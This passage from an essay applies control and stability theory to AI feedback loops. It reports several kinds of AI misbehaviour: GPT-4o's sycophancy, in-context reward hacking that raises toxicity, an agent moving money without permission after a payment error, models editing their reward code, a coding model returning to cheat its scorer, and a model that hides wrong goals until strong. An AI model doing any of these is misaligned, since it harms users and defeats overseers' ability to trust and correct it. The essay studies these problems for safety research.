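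The averaging in the last row does not work for self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a video platform promotes whatever it predicts people will watch for longest, and r is 1.2. Plain retraining multiplies the error by 1.2 each time, and averaging only reduces this to 1.1, just as lowering the gain of a governor with a backward linkage only slows the runaway. A penalty above 0.2 stops the error from growing. Hardt proves that, however strongly the model influences the outcome, retraining with a strong enough penalty finds the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as a video's quality. The predictions are in the right proportions to one another, but their overall size is off.

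He also shows how to avoid the wait. The forecasts 10, 8 and 10.4 changed by −2 and then by 2.4, so r must be −1.2, and the developer can calculate the self-consistent forecast of 9.1 at once. This works only if r stays constant and there is enough data to keep noise from hiding the pattern.

Some loops have no stable point. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps in the outcome are common in practice, because decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold, as when a lender approves everyone above a fixed score.

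### Approval as a reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour known as sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

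In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. On 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely, and it combines many kinds of rating into one reward. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to this reward. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

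In this loop, the model gets users' approval as feedback. This reinforces agreeable answers, because a user who enjoys flattery has no reason to click thumbs-down when an answer is slightly too flattering. A governor counteracts speed above a set value, but this loop has no set value for flattery, so the other reward signals or staff have to limit it.

Some expert testers warned OpenAI staff that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its trial with a small group of users went well. The trial could not have ruled out sycophancy, since it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the company had used in training. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when trial results looked good.

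OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so ratings of one version could affect the next only after weeks or months, but the company withdrew this version within days. Feedback on earlier versions had pushed the model towards flattery once, and OpenAI removed the new version before its own ratings, presumably even more favourable, could train a successor. The episode therefore does not show a complete runaway. The account also lists several changes that may have contributed, without an estimate of the effect of the clicks alone.

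### Feedback without retraining

A model can complete a feedback loop in minutes if it receives the results of its last attempt and tries again. Its weights stay the same, and the feedback acts through the text in its context. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan, Jones and colleagues studied such models pursuing a stated goal. They used the term "in-context reward hacking" for cases where the model improves its score on the goal but also causes unintended side effects.

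In one experiment, a model wrote posts for a social network and revised them to get more engagement, with another language model standing in for the audience. Both engagement and toxicity rose over the rounds. In another kind of loop, the feedback comes as error messages. An agent that gets an insufficient-funds error while paying a bill may look for a workaround, such as moving money from another account without permission. It treats the error, which was meant to stop the payment, as information about which methods fail.

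Testing single answers can miss this because each step may be small. Suppose a model writes five versions of a post and keeps the most engaging, and engagement and toxicity have a correlation of 0.5. On average, the winner is about 0.6 standard deviations more toxic than a typical version. If each winner is the starting point for the next five versions, the shift after ten rounds is about 5.8 standard deviations. It would be smaller if posts became harder to make more engaging, but nothing in the engagement score reverses it.

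*Honesty to Subterfuge* reported a related result for GPT-4o, o1-preview and their smaller versions. Earlier researchers had trained models on a series of tasks with exploitable scoring until the models learned to cheat, in some cases by editing the code that calculated their reward. The models in this paper could find ways to game a task without that training, by reflecting on their previous attempts and trying again. They date from 2024 and have long since been replaced, so the result shows that the loop exists but not how strong it is in current models.

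The score gives this loop a direction. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a fixed model that repeatedly processes its own output under the same instructions, with no outside feedback. Sentence variety can rise or fall in such a chain because the process doesn't select for anything.

The number of attempts limits the loop, and so does any check outside the score, such as a person who must approve each payment. Starting a new conversation usually clears all the accumulated feedback, but this no longer protects against the loop if developers train on the high-scoring attempts, because the loop then becomes a form of training on model output.

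### Hunting or runaway

| Loop | Lag | What limits it | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on model output | one model generation | old data and fresh outside data | loss of variety, or runaway if the same errors repeat |
| Retraining on a changed world | one retraining | weak influence, penalties, averaging | runaway if self-fulfilling, hunting if self-defeating |
| User approval as a reward | weeks to months | other rewards and staff judgement | runaway |
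| Refining output against live feedback | one attempt | number of attempts and outside checks | runaway |

Ordinary model collapse does not fit either category well. The variance in the first example shrinks by 1% a generation and settles at zero, so the loop is strictly stable. But like an engine running steadily at a useless speed, it settles at the wrong value.

Hunting requires a correction that can overshoot, and only retraining on self-defeating predictions has one built in among these four loops. The mathematics of that case is clear, but the alternating sequences in the literature are constructed examples. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on simulated loan applicants, and Hardt mentions traffic forecasts but doesn't measure any. Nobody seems to have documented a deployed model whose predictions swung back and forth from one retraining to the next. Clear hunting in AI has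 so far appeared only in training, where gradient descent oscillates at its stability limit.

Staff can also turn a runaway loop into one that could hunt, by correcting it too strongly and too late. The closest example is ChatGPT's manner. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025. In August it announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal, and in November, by OpenAI's account, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Hunting with a lag of a few months would produce a similar shift from too warm to too cold and back. But these were three different models, each with many other changes, and complaints are a poor measure of warmth. Distinguishing hunting from a series of separate decisions would require measuring warmth the same way on every release, over several more reversals.

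## The case for and against a stability theory for AI

The history of governors suggests an argument about AI:

1. Sound parts can form an unstable loop.
2. Trial and error produced cures for hunting, but no general condition for avoiding it.
3. A mathematical theory supplied that condition.
4. AI loops resemble governors in the relevant way.
5. AI therefore needs a comparable theory.

Researchers who want such a theory usually point to aircraft and power grids rather than governors, but they reason in much the same way.

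### How well the argument fits the record

Sound parts can form an unstable loop, as Maxwell's compound governor showed. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) simulated a newer example, an agent that switches between two controllers for the same system. If the delay in the loop is negligible, their equations have roots at −1.49 ± 1.36i with one controller and at −0.10 and −2.36 with the other, so either controller alone keeps the system stable. But if the agent alternates very rapidly, giving each controller half the time, the system behaves like the average of the two. That average has roots at 1.14 and −3.86, so a disturbance doubles about every 0.6 seconds. In the simulations, the system settled only if the agent stayed with each controller for at least roughly 1.2 to 1.35 seconds.

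Engineers found cures for governor instability by trial and error, without a general condition for stability, although Airy had analysed one kind of telescope drive mathematically by 1840. AI is in a similar position. Simon and colleagues write that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice.

A theory then supplied the missing condition for stability, but few governor builders used it, and effective designs existed by 1900 anyway. Telephone amplifiers are a better precedent for a stability theory for AI, because Nyquist's method of predicting stability from measured responses replaced trial and error in their design.

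Some AI feedback loops resemble governors more closely than others. The resemblance is closest in training, where gradient descent has an exact limit of 2/η on the curvature, with η being the learning rate. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers know the "equations of motion" of this process and can record every weight and gradient. Retraining a model on data it has influenced also has a stability condition, but most current models violate its assumptions.

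Researchers have mostly described, rather than measured, the feedback loops that run through people. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a control loop in which the model is the system, people's ratings are the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller. The description is apt, but it doesn't provide a gain or a lag, and nobody can apply Routh's test without such numbers. OpenAI, for example, did not estimate how strongly users' clicks had pushed GPT-4o towards flattery.

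Most of the loops outside training also tend to run away rather than hunt. Maxwell's roots describe both behaviors, but an engineer can often predict runaway just by checking whether the loop reinforces or opposes a disturbance. The switching agent is an exception. The harder mathematics deals with corrections that overshoot, so it becomes more useful once developers add their own corrections.

### Feedback during self-improvement

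One proposal would add feedback to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Developers are unlikely to give the first system values precise enough to survive every later round. Instead, they could test each new model, measure how far it has moved from a target and correct it before the next round.

Suppose that without correction a model's deviation from the target grows by 10% each round, and that developers subtract k times the deviation they measure. Each round then multiplies the deviation by 1.1 − k, so it shrinks if k is between 0.1 and 2.1. If each correction relies on test results from the previous model, the upper limit on k falls to 1. Developers can avoid this delay by pausing until the tests are finished, an advantage over mill engineers, whose engines keep turning while the governor responds.

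With feedback, the accuracy of the tests matters more than the model's starting point. If the tests measure the deviation with a constant error b and k is 0.5, the model ends up 1.25b away from the target, wherever it began.

The 10% in this example is invented. Critics of the proposal object that nobody knows the real dynamics of self-improvement, or even which quantities to track. Values also may not vary smoothly. If a small change in training can switch a behaviour on or off, linearisation will not describe that behaviour.

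Supporters can reply that control often works with only a crude model of the system being controlled. Watt's governor regulated engines for decades before anyone wrote equations for the engine and governor together. But Watt knew that narrowing the valve would slow the engine. An AI developer needs to be equally sure that a correction pushes the AI in the right direction, and that is hard to know if retraining might teach it to pass the test without changing what the test was meant to measure.

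A second objection is that developers who could measure misalignment reliably could train it away without control theory. This is slightly overstated, because training is itself a feedback loop with limited gain, and deviations can appear after training ends. But most of the difficulty is in measuring misalignment and defining the target, and control theory assumes both have already been done.

### Control theory inside the model

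Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, needs formal control theory because many alignment results concern particular models and are hard to generalise. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to social institutions, and suggests that researchers specify which layer a safeguard acts on and how it affects the others.

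His worked example connects two of the layers. In the training layer, each step changes the weights by a chosen correction plus some noise. In the layer above, a safety score is a fixed linear combination of those weights, plus noise. Standard methods then find the correction with the lowest expected penalty. With a single weight and equal penalties for errors and corrections, the best controller removes about 62% of the error at each step, like a stepwise governor with k = 0.62.

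The example treats a model's safety score as a known weighted sum of its weights, which is not true of real models. The training part also penalises distance from a set of ideal weights, but a developer who had those weights could load them directly. The example does show how control theory could link two layers if somebody supplied the equations.

Perrier anticipates the objection that language models are too complex for control theory. He replies that stochastic and robust control are designed for uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still provide useful bounds. Robust control tolerates error in a model of the system, but an engineer has to specify how large that error could be. Perrier also responds to the objection from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it, by saying that this affects every method that optimises anything. That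 is a fair defence of control theory against rival methods, but it doesn't solve the problem.

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes controllers that already run on real models. It treats a generative model as a set of nested processes. Information passes between the words of a text, then from layer to layer of the network. The network runs once for each new piece of output, and each finished output is one step in an exchange with a user or the outside world.

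One of their controllers adjusts the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. It uses a weighted sum of the activations to measure some feature of the text, such as negativity. The controller does nothing while this sum stays within an allowed range. If the upper limit is 0.6 and the sum is 0.9, it makes the smallest change to the activations that lowers the sum by 0.3. This correction cannot overshoot at that layer, because it acts without lag and the sum changes in exact proportion to the correction.

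With this method, researchers made the language model Llama-3-8B's text less negative while keeping it about as natural. They also slowed a simulated robot without lowering its success rate. But none of these controllers accounts for the others. Amo Alonso and Pavone acknowledge that nobody has yet designed a controller that coordinates all the levels, even though a correction at a slow level disturbs the faster ones. Maxwell's compound governor shows why such coordination matters.

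They also report a proof about skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Without them, the activations for different words converge exponentially towards the same values as they pass through the network, so later layers can no longer distinguish the words. Such a network is an example of a system that reliably settles into a useless state. A strong enough skip connection slows the convergence.

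Another test in *Controllable AI* measures which outputs a user can reach. Researchers tried to steer the model Gemma3-4B to different levels of formality by correcting it over five turns of conversation, and could reliably reach barely half of the range. With 20 levels, a sample of 117 conversations is enough to find, with 95% confidence, every level that has at least a 5% chance of appearing in each conversation. A behaviour that appears once in 1,000 conversations has only an 11% chance of appearing in that sample. The test's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the rare outputs that safety often depends on. Amo Alonso and Pavone call their framework "far from being a finished theory".

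### A stability theorem for agents

Eslami and Yu come closest to a stability criterion for AI agents. They study an agent that helps run a physical system. The agent can adjust its controller's settings, switch controllers, rearrange its own components and revise its goals, and each of these changes can destabilize the system.

The theorem uses a Lyapunov function, V, a number that resembles stored energy. It is zero when everything is at its target and positive otherwise, so the system settles if V keeps shrinking. The main assumptions are as follows:

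- V always lies between two fixed multiples of the squared distance from the target.
- While the agent leaves everything alone, V shrinks at a rate of at least γ.
- Adjusting settings at a speed of up to ρ slows this decay by at most Lρ, and revising goals at a speed of up to η slows it by at most Hη.
- The total delay never exceeds τ, and it slows the decay by at most βτ.
- Switching controllers multiplies V by at most p and happens on average no more than once every S seconds. Rearranging components multiplies V by at most q and happens no more than once every R seconds.

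The system then settles exponentially if

γ > Lρ + Hη + βτ + (ln p)/S + (ln q)/R.

In the proof, V shrinks between switches at a rate of γ minus the first three losses. Multiplying V by p every S seconds has the same long-run effect as growth at a rate of (ln p)/S, and rearrangements contribute a growth rate in the same way. Eslami and Yu call γ a stability budget that all the agent's activities share, so an agent that adapts faster, for instance, has to switch less often.

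They simulated two runs, in which each switch also counted as a rearrangement and the goals stayed fixed.

| Run | Decay rate γ | Cost of adapting | Cost of delay | Cost of switching | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0.609 | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.197 | 0.217 |
| Diverged | 0.609 | 2.800 | 0.500 | 1.971 | −4.662 |

The theorem needs a repair before it covers an agent that adapts. Its measure of distance from the target, V, includes the agent's settings and goals, yet the theorem requires V to shrink towards zero while they stay fixed. That is impossible if a setting is fixed away from its target, because V then stays above zero. Eslami and Yu's simpler theorem, which covers only adaptation and switching, avoids this problem because its V measures only the state of the physical system. If the settings and goals are also left out of V in the full inequality, it guarantees that the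 physical system and the agent's memory settle, provided the settings and goals stay within bounds.

The decay rate in the table is also too high because it was calculated for one controller without the delayed part of its feedback. With that part included, the slowest root is about −0.10. V grows with the square of the distance, so it can shrink at a rate of at most about 0.20. The costs in the first run add up to 0.39, which is more than that, so the theorem could not have certified the run, even though the run settled. Eslami and Yu describe their condition as conservative, meaning that a system can fail it and still be stable.

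They add that checking the assumptions "may be nontrivial" for language models. To find L, for example, a developer would need to know how much each change the model might make could raise V. But a developer can enforce some of the other terms without understanding the model. One method has the agent switch to one controller when a score rises above h and switch back only when the score falls below −h. If the score changes by at most m per second, at least 2h/m seconds pass between switches. With h at 2 and m at 1, the agent stays with each controller for at least 4 seconds, whatever makes the score change.

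### Is a model's error a bounded disturbance?

Language models can also give a machine bad instructions. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems that face this problem. They recommend that a conventional controller act many times a second to keep the machine stable, while the language model changes its targets or limits every few seconds or minutes. They treat the model's slowness as a delay, a confident but wrong answer as a bounded disturbance, and a failed request as a lost message, after which the machine keeps its last instruction.

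In the equations, the model's instruction is the ideal one plus an error δ. If the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the instruction, the error disturbs the machine by at most L times the size of δ. A suitable inner controller then keeps the machine within a range that depends on the largest error.

A machine whose deviation x follows dx/dt = −x + δ shows why the bound matters. If δ always stays between −0.5 and 0.5, x ends up within 0.5 of zero. But if the model responds to each deviation by increasing it, so that δ is 1.2x, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.2x. Any deviation then grows exponentially, and the error δ grows with it, eventually exceeding any fixed bound.

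Du and Chan call their argument "a design template, not a theorem", and later concede that nobody can yet bound the error in general. A language model may sound just as confident when it is wrong, so its stated probabilities don't measure its error rate. Some methods attach statistical guarantees to a model's plans, but these guarantees still allow exceptions. If a model issues an instruction every 10 seconds and one in 1,000 has an error above the assumed bound, there will be about nine such errors a day.

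Engineers can justify a bound on the error in a model's instructions by imposing it from outside. If a model chooses the set speed for an engine, the engine's controller accepts only speeds between 95 and 105, and the right speed lies in that range, then no instruction can be wrong by more than 10. This guarantee comes from the limiter and the controller, so it would hold even if the model chose speeds at random, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen speed is a good one. If the model also chooses between controllers, the designer still has to limit how often it switches.

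Few of the systems in the survey have even this kind of analysis. Du and Chan found that guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the fast loop. Developers can verify a program that a model wrote in advance, but when a model moves a robot directly, they mostly rely on tests.

### Errors that do not show

A stable loop can hold a bad target as firmly as a good one. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, would have been just as unwelcome if it had settled at a constant level. Control theorists can fairly reply that every regulator has this limitation, and that a good target is of little use if the loop cannot hold it. But stability is only part of what people want from AI, and in many cases the smaller part.

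Mill owners could see an engine hunting, whereas a model with a wrong goal may behave well in every test. Control theory calls this difficulty a lack of observability. A system is observable if measurements of its output are enough to work out its internal state. Suppose a model has two tendencies, one shrinking by 10% per round and the other growing by 10%, and a test responds only to the first. The readings improve every round while the second tendency doubles in about seven rounds, and no controller that relies on this test can correct it.

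Developers can read every weight and activation in their own models, which is far more access than any engineer had to a boiler, but it is difficult to know what to look for. The sensors in *Controllable AI* learn from activations that people have already labelled, for example as negative or positive. Training a sensor to detect hidden goals would require labelled examples, which developers have only for hidden goals they have deliberately created or already caught.

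Some critics add that drift is the wrong thing to worry about, because an early model could have the wrong goals from the start and cooperate only while it is too weak to do otherwise. Feedback that kept its successors close to it would then preserve those goals.

Unlike a steam engine, a model may also respond to being regulated. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe an experiment in which a model learning to solve coding tasks could rewrite the program that scored it. It first tried to cheat, failed, and turned to solving the tasks. Once cheating yielded more reward than further improvement, it went back to cheating. A developer who tested the model while it was solving the tasks would have found it well behaved and apparently settled.

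One remedy is to penalise a model for moving too far from a trusted earlier version. This limits drift but does not repair the faulty score. Perrier suggests using game theory, which treats the model as a player with its own objective and looks for strategies that neither side would want to change alone. He acknowledges that the resulting equations may be too hard to solve. They also require the developer to write down the model's objective, even though that objective is in doubt.

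### Progress without a theory

Governors improved largely without stability theory, so perhaps AI can too. Simon and colleagues answer a version of this objection by pointing out that steam engines helped to inspire thermodynamics, which went on to explain much more than engines. They expect neural networks to inspire a similar science, which they call learning mechanics. They think it should, among other things, reduce the trial and error in choosing training settings and give safety research a firmer foundation.

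Their example supports the idea that a theory can grow out of a technology, but not that the technology needs the theory first, since steam engines had been in use for more than a century before thermodynamics took shape. Thermodynamics was also a different kind of theory from Maxwell's. It limits an engine with a boiler at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C to turning at most about 26% of its heat into work, but it doesn't predict whether the engine's governor will hunt. Learning mechanics is similar, in that Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of average behaviour more than worst-case guarantees such as a stability criterion.

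Trial and error suited governors because their failures were easy to notice and usually easy to undo. An owner could see an engine racing, stop it and try a heavier flywheel. Loss spikes in training cost more, but developers can similarly see them on a graph and return to a saved copy of the model. A hidden goal gives no such signal, so the governor builders' success is poor evidence that developers could find and fix one by trial and error. A stability theory would not necessarily help them either, because Maxwell and Routh began with equations of motion whose coefficients an engineer could measure, and nobody has such equations for a model's goals.
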